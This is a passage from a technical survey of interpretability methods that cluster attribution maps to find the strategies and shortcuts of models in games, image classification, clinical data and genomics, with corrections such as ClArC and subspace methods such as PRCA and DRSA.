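SpRAy divided the heatmaps from about 95 seconds of play into three main clusters. One covered the early phase at the right-hand pipe, which took up about 30% of the time. The other two covered the left-hand pipe, with the ball high or low, and together made up about half the time. Clustering the game frames instead of the heatmaps produced many more clusters, because the frames also differ in details that have little bearing on the next action. The data came from a single recorded session, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the clusters are better evidence about the phases of one game than about the strategies the agent uses in general.

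### From ball to paddle to tunnel

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and knocks out bricks from above. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed how agents acquired this tactic by saving 200 snapshots of a network during training. They repeated the training six times and gave every snapshot the same 500 frames, taken from a game played by a fully trained agent. For each object in a frame, they computed

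$$r=\frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance in the whole frame}}\times\frac{\text{area of the frame}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the object's share of the relevance equals its share of the frame. An object that covers 1% of the frame and gets 20% of the relevance has a value of 20.

Relevance rose first on the ball, when the agents could still barely play. It rose on the paddle a few snapshots later and on the tunnel after about 40 to 50 snapshots, then levelled off at around the 80th. This order makes sense because losing the ball does immediate harm, while a tunnel helps only much later. Because the frames were fixed, the researchers could measure the relevance of a tunnel even for agents that could not yet dig one.

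The pattern depended on the network and the attribution method. In a smaller network with one fewer layer near the output, the tunnel never gained much relevance, and the agent returned only three balls out of four. When the researchers used the size of the gradient instead of LRP, the maps showed no response to the tunnel for any of the six agents. A tunnel can matter to a prediction even where small changes to its pixels would barely affect that prediction, but anyone with only the gradient maps would have concluded that the agents' strategy did not change.

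Relevance on the tunnel doesn't imply a general understanding of the game either. After losing a ball late in the game, a fully trained agent could get stuck, moving its paddle against the wall instead of pressing the button for a new ball. It started again only because the system chose 10% of its actions at random.

### Attention trajectories

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more agents and tested more of its results. They use "attention" to mean the share of attribution that falls on an object, not the attention layers in language models. An attention trajectory tracks these shares during training. The paper cites an earlier finding that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on attribution heatmaps of game-playing agents.

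The first experiment compared four learning algorithms on four Atari games, with ten agents per algorithm and the same network architecture. In Breakout, all the agents soon shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle, before they played noticeably better. Agents trained with DQN, the kind of deep Q-learning that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used, and with its variant QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which adjust the choice of action directly.

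The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO had all reached about 400 points in the unaltered game, so their scores did not indicate that QR-DQN would fail. Three other attribution methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

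A second experiment used versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, only the first ball earned rewards, but the trained agents still gave some attention to the second. Beylier and colleagues set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and those trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes went for it too. Swapping the colours of the balls didn't change the agents' preferences.

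The third experiment is less convincing. An agent controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. It received an image and readings of its own joints and muscles, and it relied heavily on the readings. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were. When they moved the buttons around during training, new agents paid more attention to the buttons but scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents. The difference in attention could therefore partly reflect how well the two groups had learned the task.

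All of these measurements require someone to list the objects in advance. That is easy for Breakout, but it means the measurements can't reveal that a network relies on something nobody thought to list, the way SpRAy did with the aeroplanes.

### From 20 classes to 1,000

ImageNet's standard set has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to inspect the eigenvalues of each. Anders and colleagues use a separability score to rank classes by how distinct their clusters are. They tested it on the ImageNet classifier VGG16 by checking the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones by eye for suspicious cues. The ranking agreed well with their judgements among the highest-scoring classes, so a high score is a good reason to inspect a class. Among the others, the ranking was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained a suspicious cue.

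The clusters revealed a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, and a grey border with a watermark around pictures of mountain bikes. Pictures of cartons had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters. The most distinct cluster for laptops consisted of almost identical computer-generated pictures of the same machine.

The researchers also clustered attributions to hidden layers. Clusters for laptops separated most clearly at the input, and those for swimming trunks at an intermediate layer. The two most distinct clusters for swimming trunks contained ordinary pictures of them. Only the third, which consisted of men's bare upper bodies, was suspicious. The algorithm can rank clusters by distinctness, but a person still has to decide which ones reflect mistakes.

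A controlled experiment with handwritten digits shows how often SpRAy misses a cue. For each digit from 0 to 9, the researchers coloured 20% of its images and trained a separate network. They then coloured every test image and counted how many the network misclassified. For five digits, the clusters separated clearly and accuracy dropped below 30%, so SpRAy had found a cue that the network used. For 8, the network often mistook coloured digits for 8s, but the separability score was close to zero. For 1, the score was high but the colour caused comparatively few errors.

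Anders and colleagues tested whether unusual images can be found from a network's activations alone, without attributions. They added a tiny grey patch to small colour photographs in two ways. In one dataset, they patched a quarter of the aeroplane pictures. In the other, they patched a tenth of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, as an attacker might do to plant a hidden trigger. A standard method for finding outliers among the activations detected the relabelled pictures perfectly, but it did no better than guessing at detecting the patched pictures of real aeroplanes. This is because a relabelled picture of a frog, for example, looks odd among aeroplanes, while a patched aeroplane still looks much like the others.

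### Taking a cue out of a network

Once a cluster has identified the images with a cue, one can try to stop the network from using it. Anders and colleagues proposed two ways, under the name Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both begin by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the cue at some layer. This gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1, which ideally represents the cue and nothing else. Both methods then replace an activation vector $a$ with

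$$h(a)=a-(v^\top a)\,v+(v^\top z)\,v,$$

where $z$ is a reference point. The formula removes whatever $a$ has in the direction $v$ and puts in the amount that $z$ has.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, sets $z$ to the average activation of images with the cue, so the formula adds the cue. The researchers apply it to randomly chosen images of all classes while they continue training the later layers. The tag then appears on cars and cats as often as on horses, so it no longer helps the network recognise horses. The projective version, P-ClArC, sets $z$ to the average activation of images without the cue. It inserts the formula into the network permanently, so the later layers process every image as if it had no tag. The original form of P-ClArC needs no further training.

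Suppose a layer has two neurons, one that responds to a horse's shape and one that responds to the tag. A tagged horse has activations (0.8, 1.0), and the average for untagged horses is (0.8, 0.1). If $v=(0,1)$, P-ClArC changes the tagged horse's activations to (0.8, 0.1), which matches the untagged average. If the estimated direction is $(0.6,\,0.8)$ instead, the result is about (0.37, 0.42), so the network loses more than half of its evidence for the shape and keeps some of the tag. The correction therefore depends on estimating the direction accurately, which requires having the right images in each group.

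Models trained without labels can have similar problems. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) found Clever Hans strategies both in image models that learn general-purpose representations and in image models that detect anomalies. The models performed worse under plausible changes in medical and industrial data. A flawed representation is especially concerning because many later models may build on it.

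### How well the clusters match the true groups

In the horse pictures, a fifth of the images had the tag and the rest did not. Delzer and Bender set SpRAy a much harder task. They used five image datasets, each with two classes and one known shortcut:

| Dataset | What defines the class | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a face is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
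| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Except for Follicles, each dataset had 1,000 images for training and validation and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right class for 98% of the images, leaving 10 exceptions in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly and the other had 10 exceptions. Of each 10 exceptions, eight were in the training set and two were in the validation set. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 1,507 images and a much weaker imbalance.

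Networks trained on these data learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, the network correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images but only 51.1% of a test set in which the shortcut was useless. Its accuracy was 1.8% on its worst group, where each group is a combination of class and shortcut.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to find the exceptions. The next table gives the number of true exceptions, the number of images they marked as exceptions, and how many of those were true exceptions. The last two columns were calculated from the group sizes and accuracies in the paper.

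| Dataset | Class | True exceptions | Marked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early stage | 125 | 92 | 70 |
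| | Growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

SpRAy gave no usable groups for asymmetric Smiling, for either version of Blond, or for the healthy tissue in symmetric Camelyon17. It worked consistently only on the Squares dataset.

To get even these results, Delzer and Bender had to draw the group boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, because standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. They tried many settings and knew what they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the shortcut in advance could have reproduced the results.

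The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, attributions to a middle layer separated bright backgrounds from dark ones better than attributions to a late layer. For the other datasets, late layers usually worked better. The clarity of the heatmaps did not reliably predict the quality of the clusters, since some readable heatmaps for faces gave poor clusters and some messy ones for Squares gave good clusters. Good clusters seem to depend on attributions that are consistent within a group and different between groups.

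Delzer and Bender give two main explanations for the failures. First, some of the shortcuts were complex or had no sharp boundary. Gender shows up in hair, make-up, beards and face shape, so its attributions do not form one simple pattern. The watermark was in every picture and only its opacity varied, unlike the tag on the horses, which was either there or not. Second, eight or ten varied images may be too few to form a recognisable cluster, especially next to a group of 490.

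Small groups cannot be the whole explanation, though. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found nine of the ten exceptions among the cancer images. Among the healthy images, where the two hospitals were equally common, only 71% of the images assigned to one hospital and 65% of those assigned to the other were assigned correctly, compared with about 50% expected from random assignment.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have been discoveries of other shortcuts. In symmetric Camelyon17, it grouped healthy images that had a black bar, which happened to appear only in that class. In Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. The networks may well have used these cues, but there were no labels to check this against. The accuracy figures count such groups as errors because they measure only whether SpRAy found the shortcut the researchers had in mind.

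### Whether the groups are good enough for a repair

The errors matter less if a correction still works with imperfect groups. Delzer and Bender applied P-ClArC, followed by further training, once with the true groups and once with those from SpRAy. They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no groups. CFKD uses a generative model to alter an image until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training set with its original label. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent, for the datasets where SpRAy was usable.

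| Dataset | No correction | P-ClArC, true groups | P-ClArC, SpRAy groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC helped in every case, even with SpRAy's groups. A related method that penalises the network's sensitivity to the direction $v$ was less reliable. On Follicles it reached 79.8% with the true groups but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than no correction.

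CFKD did best on four of the five, but it had an advantage because its teacher, a second network standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data. None of the other methods had access to such data. CFKD made no difference on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

Small differences in the table mean little. The researchers chose the settings for P-ClArC by accuracy on the validation set, where most small groups had only two images, so one image classified correctly by chance could decide which version they kept. That is probably why P-ClArC did better on Follicles with SpRAy's groups than with the true groups. With the true groups, the researchers passed over a version that would have scored 81.1% on the test set.

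## Strategies found in models of clinical tables and DNA

Tables of patient records don't have the alignment problem of photographs, since each column holds the same measurement for every patient. One could cluster the patients directly on their measurements, but the measurements have different units, and the table doesn't show which of them matter for the outcome.

Shapley values help with both difficulties. Suppose each extra unit of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, adds 1 to a model's log odds of kidney failure, and height has no effect. Patients A and B are both 160 cm tall and have creatinine levels of 1 and 3. Patient C has a level of 1 and is 190 cm tall. In the raw data, A is 2 away from B and 30 away from C. In attribution space, A is still 2 away from B but is at the same point as C, because every axis is now in log odds and height no longer affects the distances. Dividing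 each column by its standard deviation would also remove the difference in units, but height would still count as much as creatinine.

### Early maps, made from decision trees

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to medical data in *Explainable AI for Trees* and called it "supervised clustering". It is supervised in the sense that a model has already learned from known outcomes which features matter.

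The models in these maps were gradient boosted decision trees, not neural networks. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features until it reaches a leaf, which holds an output. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Lundberg and colleagues chose trees because they predicted better than neural networks on all three of their medical datasets, and because exact Shapley values are quick to compute for trees. When a feature is absent, their algorithm follows both branches of any test on it and averages the results. A feature that no tree tests therefore gets a score of exactly zero.

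The first map covered 14,407 people from an American health survey of the early 1970s. A model used 79 features of each person to predict their risk of death over the next twenty years. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, produced many groups of people with similar risks for similar reasons. This is a useful way to sort people by the reasons for their risk, but it doesn't prove that they fall into distinct types, because hierarchical clustering produces groups from any data.

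The second map covered 10,745 clinic visits by 3,939 people with chronic kidney disease. The model used 333 features to predict whether their kidneys would fail within four years. The first two principal components of the Shapley values separated two groups of risk factors, one including blood creatinine and the other including urine protein. Principal component analysis of the raw data did not show this separation. Doctors already measure both creatinine and protein because they give complementary information.

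### Two routes to the same class

Real patients don't come with a list of the correct strategies, so a simulation makes a better test. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, drew 1,500 points with ten features, each spread evenly between −5 and 5. They assigned each point to one of three classes at random, with probabilities that depended on the scores

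$$f_1=4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2+\dots,\qquad f_2=4x_1x_2-4x_1-4x_2+\dots,\qquad f_3=0.$$

The dots stand for smaller contributions from the other eight features. If we ignore these, the point $(3,3)$ has $f_1=60$ and $f_2=12$, so it almost certainly belongs to class 1. The point $(-3,-3)$ has the two scores reversed and belongs to class 2. At $(3,-3)$ and $(-3,3)$, both scores are −36, so these points belong to class 3. A point can therefore belong to class 3 when the first feature is positive and the second is negative, or the reverse.

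A UMAP plot of the raw data showed no clusters. Lin and Fukuyama then trained boosted trees, which were 90% accurate, and plotted the Shapley values. These formed four clusters, one each for classes 1 and 2 and two for class 3, which matched the two routes. The data points were spread evenly, so the clusters could not have come from gaps in the data.

A finer clustering gave five groups instead of four, because the group where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive split in two according to one of the minor features. Lin and Fukuyama see this as evidence that the method can detect small effects, but it also means that someone who didn't know the formula could reasonably report five strategies.

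They also applied the method to data from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, with 39 features for each of 2,422 people. The trees classified people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's with 93% accuracy. In the raw data, healthy people formed two groups that differed in their number of copies of a gene variant linked to the disease. These groups merged in the Shapley values, which suggests that the variant contributed similarly to the predictions for both.

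Two clusters of Alzheimer's patients had almost identical average predictions, but for different reasons. In one, the average score towards Alzheimer's was 1.91 for the Clinical Dementia Rating, which comes from interviews with the patient and a carer, and 0.22 for a short test called the Mini-Mental State Examination. In the other, the averages were 0.57 and 1.21. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the two groups might need different treatment. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because both tests measure impairment and the study did not compare treatments.

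### How far the clusters depend on the model

In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, the same researchers repeated the procedure with a single decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. The third dataset in the table contains handwritten digits, and the network used for it was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.

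| Data | | Single tree | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| | Clusters | Four large, many tiny | Four | Four |
| Alzheimer's | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | Clusters | One for each leaf | Several within each diagnosis | Healthy people apart, the rest in a continuous band |
| Digits | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| | Clusters | One for each leaf | Largely one for each digit | 5, 7, 8 and 9 apart, the rest merged |

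In the simulation, the maps from all three models showed the same four main clusters. On the Alzheimer's data, the models were about equally accurate, but each gave a different map. Part of the reason is that trees change their output in jumps. Suppose risk rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as a single feature $x$ goes from 0 to 1. A network that learns this gives $x$ a score of $x-0.5$, so the patients form a continuous line. A tree that splits only at $x=0.5$ outputs 0.25 or 0.75, so every patient's score is either −0.25 or 0.25, and the map shows two clusters.

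The comparison was not entirely fair, because the neural network could not handle missing values and used only the 737 people with complete records. The researchers also warn that UMAP tends to divide data into too many clusters. When they coloured the network's map by the clusters from the boosted trees, patients from the same cluster were still close together, but the gaps between clusters had disappeared. The models may therefore have ordered the patients similarly and differed mainly in whether the order had gaps.

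Even the same type of model did not always give the same clusters. The 2025 study found seven clusters in the Alzheimer's data, three of them for Alzheimer's patients, while the 2026 study found eight, two of them for Alzheimer's patients. Both studies found the contrast between the two cognitive tests, so a contrast like this seems safer to rely on than the number of clusters.

Lin and Fukuyama recommend boosted trees for finding subgroups because the trees produce clearer clusters. But clear clusters can come from the jumps in a tree's output, so they are weak evidence that the patients themselves fall into types.

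The convolutional network was the most accurate model on the digits, but its map was one of the least separated. The network can recognise a stroke wherever it appears, but the same stroke covers different pixels in different images, so the Shapley vectors differ between those images.

A further problem is that irrelevant features drop out of the map only if the model ignores them. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) studied networks that combine several kinds of molecular measurements. It found that a large number of noise features could distort the ranking of features that strongly predicted the outcome. The paper's tentative explanation is that a network given enough noise features is likely to find some that happen to reduce its training error.

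### Cutting out motifs

DNA models take a sequence of the bases A, C, G and T and predict something a laboratory can measure, such as whether a protein binds to it. Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. A motif can occur anywhere in a sequence and on either strand, so attribution vectors from different parts of the genome don't line up any better than those from handwritten digits.

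TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe, solves this by clustering short stretches of DNA instead of whole sequences:

1. It adds up the attributions in a window that slides along each sequence and keeps the windows whose totals stand out from those expected by chance. One way to estimate chance is to score shuffled sequences. The program cuts out the best windows with a few bases on either side, and these pieces are called seqlets.
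2. It slides pairs of seqlets past each other, on both strands, and records the similarity at the best alignment.
3. It clusters the seqlets with an algorithm that looks for groups with unusually strong links inside them.
4. It aligns the seqlets in each cluster and averages them into a motif. It then trims the edges, repeats the clustering, splits clusters that seem to mix two motifs, and merges near-duplicates.

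The similarity in the second step is designed for noisy scores. For two seqlets with scores $u_i$ and $v_i$, it is

$$J(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i\operatorname{sign}(u_iv_i)\,\min(|u_i|,|v_i|)}{\sum_i\max(|u_i|,|v_i|)}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other sets. The first, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), matches the original at one position, and the second, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), matches it at six. Ordinary correlation is higher for the first set (0.98) than for the second (0.87) because it multiplies scores, so the single large value dominates. The formula above gives 4/11 for the first and 7/11 for the second.

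The comparison also includes hypothetical scores, which estimate what each of the other three bases would have scored at a position. Two seqlets with different bases can therefore count as similar if the network responds to the same pattern in both.

The results of one of the two available clustering algorithms varied so much between runs that the program runs it 200 times and measures how often each pair of seqlets ends up in the same cluster.

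The result is a list of motifs for a whole genome. A complete strategy may require two motifs a certain distance apart, and the program loses this arrangement when it separates them.

### Mutating one sequence many times

SEAM keeps the arrangement by studying one stretch of DNA at a time. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) usually start from a natural sequence and make 100,000 copies, changing each base with a probability of 10%. They compute each copy's attribution vector, typically with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for networks. All the copies share the same positions, so it makes sense to compare whole vectors. They then cluster the vectors and average those in each cluster to reduce noise.

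They then return to the sequences and use entropy to measure how much each position varies within a cluster. With a mutation rate of 10%, a position that plays no part in forming the cluster has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If every copy in the cluster has the same base at a position, the entropy there is 0, which suggests that the cluster's mechanism needs this base. An entropy well above 0.63 suggests that the cluster consists of copies in which mutations have broken a motif at that position.

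In a model of gene activity in fruit fly cells, all the copies in one cluster shared a single mutation. It turned a binding site for an activating protein into one for a repressing protein, and the predicted activity dropped sharply.

A more complex case came from a model that predicts where transcription starts in human DNA. The sequences in one cluster near the gene *PIK3R3* shared two mutations. Together, the mutations created a motif called a CAAT box, increased the predicted activity and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. Each mutation alone had little effect. The natural sequence already contained an initiator, a motif where transcription can start, but the model treated it as inactive until the CAAT box appeared next to it.

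TF-MoDISco could list the CAAT box and the initiator as two motifs, but it could not show that the initiator depends on the CAAT box. It also works from sequences that exist in the genome, so it could not show which two mutations would switch this sequence from one mechanism to the other. However, TF-MoDISco covers more sequences, since SEAM needs a new set of mutated copies for every stretch of DNA.

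SEAM can also measure interactions between binding sites. It takes the median prediction for clusters in which both sites, only one, or neither is intact, and combines these medians as in the interaction term for the copyright tag and the horse. This recovers some of what single-base scores leave out, although the clusters still come from those scores.

Seitz and colleagues report that their findings hold across different mutation rates, clustering algorithms, numbers of clusters and attribution methods. They divided the *PIK3R3* map into 200 clusters, but these do not necessarily correspond to 200 natural mechanisms. The map for laboratory data on one protein showed a continuous range of binding strengths.

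All the switches described here are predictions. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* that DNA models can perform well on sequences similar to their training data but behave inconsistently when the DNA is mutated. A copy with a tenth of its bases changed may be very different from any sequence in the network's training data.

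### Accurate networks with unreliable attributions

Both methods start from the scores of individual bases, which can be poor even when the network predicts very accurately. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) trained a standard convolutional network to nearly perfect test accuracy on a binding task for which they knew the true motifs. For five sequences, they computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, a relative of DeepSHAP, and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one base at a time and records the effect on the output. The scores were so noisy that the motif was difficult to locate. The attribution methods even gave conflicting results on whether the bases in the true motif counted for or against binding.

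Five sequences are only an illustration, and Tseng and colleagues were arguing for an alternative. A broader comparison in *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate explanations of DNA models, supports the same conclusion. It applied five attribution methods to the same trained models, and the average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4 for all models and datasets. The comparison ignored the signs of the scores, so disagreement about signs could not have lowered the correlations.

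Attribution methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they measure different things. If a sequence contains two motifs and either is enough for binding, as in the OR rule, in silico mutagenesis gives each motif a score of zero, while Shapley values split the credit between them.

Scores from different attribution methods can legitimately differ even in sign. DNA models represent each position by four numbers, 1 for the base present and 0 for the others. If a linear model of binding has a weight of 0.2 for A at some position and 0.4 for each other base, Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline gives an A there a score of 0.2. In silico mutagenesis gives the same A a negative score, because replacing it with any other base would raise the output by 0.2.

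The weakness of this score is its zero baseline, which represents a position with no base, and no DNA sequence has one. If we add 1 to all four weights and subtract 1 from the model's constant, every prediction for real DNA stays the same, but the score for A rises to 1.2. This can happen because the data don't constrain a network in directions normal to the data manifold. Subtracting the average of the four weights from each weight removes this freedom, and A then scores −0.15 in both versions.

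### What researchers have proposed

Nagai and colleagues recommend this kind of correction, and SEAM applies it to all its attributions. The correction can't remove the other cause they describe, which is that training rewards accurate predictions but not smooth functions. A network can fit the data well even if its output changes erratically between similar sequences, which makes its gradients unstable.

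*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* proposes choosing among trained networks by how consistent their attribution maps are. This seems sensible when several networks are equally accurate, although a network could consistently rely on the wrong cue.

Another approach is to average out the roughness. SQUID, an earlier method from the SEAM group, fits a simpler function to the network's predictions in a chosen region of sequences (*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, 2024). That function's parameters can directly represent the effects of motifs and their interactions. The method requires too much computation to use on more than a few regions of interest.

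Tseng and colleagues instead build motifs into the first layer of their network, ARGMINN. This layer consists of pattern detectors, and training penalises two detectors for responding to the same bases. Each detector should then learn one motif, which researchers can read from its weights. In a simulation with a single true motif, ARGMINN found it once, while TF-MoDISco reported it 17 times in slightly different forms. Counting each of those clusters as a strategy would have greatly overstated the number of strategies. However, TF-MoDISco's best version of a motif was sometimes closer to the truth than ARGMINN's, and on laboratory data ARGMINN did not predict better than standard networks.

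*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the network with models that people can read in full, such as small decision trees. These use features like the number of times C is followed by G. The program checks whether each feature is still selected when the data change slightly, whether it predicts the outcome alone, and whether the model gets worse without it. In one study of mouse DNA, the task was to distinguish early sites, where a chemical mark on chromatin returns first, from late sites, which it reaches later. The density of C followed by G ranked a random early site above a random late one 84% of the time, and the best models with ten features did so 87% of the time.

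Such a model can be read directly, so it needs no separate attributions, which could disagree. But it describes a pattern in the data, and a network trained on the same data may have learned a different one. In one of their five case studies, Saveliev and colleagues therefore fitted their models to the predictions of AlphaGenome, a large DNA network, instead of to laboratory measurements.

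## Attributing decisions to parts of the network instead of the input

A heatmap shows where in a photograph the network found evidence, but not what kind. If a network recognises some zebras by their stripes and others by their outline, both sets of heatmaps highlight the same pixels, so clustering them would probably give one strategy instead of two.

Inside the network, the two kinds of evidence may be separate. Suppose one hidden neuron responds to stripes and another to the outline. A zebra recognised by its stripes could have scores of (4, 0) for these neurons and one recognised by its outline (0, 4), even if the heatmaps are identical. The scores of hidden neurons can also be similar when the heatmaps differ. Moving the zebra within the image changes the heatmap, but in a convolutional network, a pattern detector's scores still add up to about the same total over all positions.

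In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) first attribute the output to groups of hidden neurons, then attribute each group's score to the pixels. Under fairly mild assumptions, the groups' heatmaps add up to the ordinary one. A pixel that gets +3 through one group and −2 through another therefore appears in the ordinary heatmap as a faint +1.

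### Directions that carry relevance

A concept in a network often corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of neurons, and rarely to a single neuron. Chormai and colleagues propose two methods, the first of which, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the directions that carry the most relevance.

Let $a$ be the vector of activations at some layer, and let $R_j$ be the relevance that LRP assigns to neuron $j$. The context vector $c$ has entries $c_j=R_j/a_j$, or 0 for inactive neurons, and describes how the output responds to each neuron. The total relevance of the layer is the inner product $a^\top c$.

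To find how much of it passes through a direction $u$ of length 1, imagine an extra layer that splits $a$ into its part along $u$ and the rest, then adds the two parts together again. This leaves the network's output unchanged. The part along $u$ supplies $(u^\top a)\,u_j$ of neuron $j$'s activation, so LRP's basic rule gives it that share of $R_j$:

$$R_u=\sum_j\frac{(u^\top a)\,u_j}{a_j}R_j=(u^\top a)(u^\top c).$$

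The first factor measures how strongly the input activates the direction, and the second how strongly the output responds to it. PRCA maximises the average of this product over many images,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u^\top a)(u^\top c)\bigr]=\tfrac12\,u^\top\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[ac^\top+ca^\top\bigr]\,u.$$

The best direction is the eigenvector of $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top+ca^\top]$ with the largest eigenvalue, and the best $d$-dimensional subspace is spanned by the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

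PCA, if we skip the step of subtracting the average, uses $\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ instead. It finds directions with large activations whether or not the output depends on them. Suppose the first of two neurons is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the second is always 1. The output equals the second neuron, so $c=(0,1)$. The two matrices are

$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbb{E}[ac^\top+ca^\top]=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

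PCA picks the first neuron, which the output ignores, and PRCA picks the second.

PRCA does not always exclude ignored neurons completely. If the first neuron is always 1 as well, PRCA selects the direction (0.38, 0.92). This direction has a relevance of 1.21 and the perpendicular direction has −0.21, for a total of 1. The direction with the most relevance can therefore include some activity that has no effect on the output.

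Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero activation also gives scores of the form $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$, but Shapley values don't have this form. Chormai and colleagues approximate the Shapley values of directions by computing Shapley values for the neurons and then using LRP's rule to pass these on to the directions.

### Splitting a decision into several parts

The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole activation space into $K$ perpendicular subspaces. Each should capture a different part of the network's evidence. If $R^+_{k,i}$ is the positive part of the relevance that subspace $k$ carries for image $i$, DRSA maximises

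$$\Biggl[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (R^+_{k,i})^2\Bigr)^{1/4}\Biggr]^2.$$

The square favors subspaces that matter a lot for some images over ones that matter a little for all. With two images, a subspace with relevances of 2 and 0 has a root mean square of 1.41, while one with relevances of 1 and 1 has a root mean square of 1. The outer average favors even scores across subspaces, which discourages any one subspace from capturing all the relevance. Two subspaces that score 1 each have an outer average of 1, while scores of 2 and 0 have an outer average of 0.5.

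No formula gives the solution directly. The algorithm starts from random subspaces and improves them step by step, so different starts could lead to different answers.

Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the class "basketball" in the image classifier VGG16, with four subspaces at an intermediate layer. In their example photograph, the four heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The researchers chose the number of subspaces, and the algorithm doesn't label them.

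Unlike a clustering that assigns each photograph to one group, DRSA gives every photograph a score for each subspace, so it can show that the network uses both the court and the ball in the same photograph. Classes can also share subspaces. In another network, DRSA found a subspace for white dots that was relevant to both monarch and admiral butterflies, and separate subspaces for the orange patterns that distinguish them.

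### How well the subspaces work

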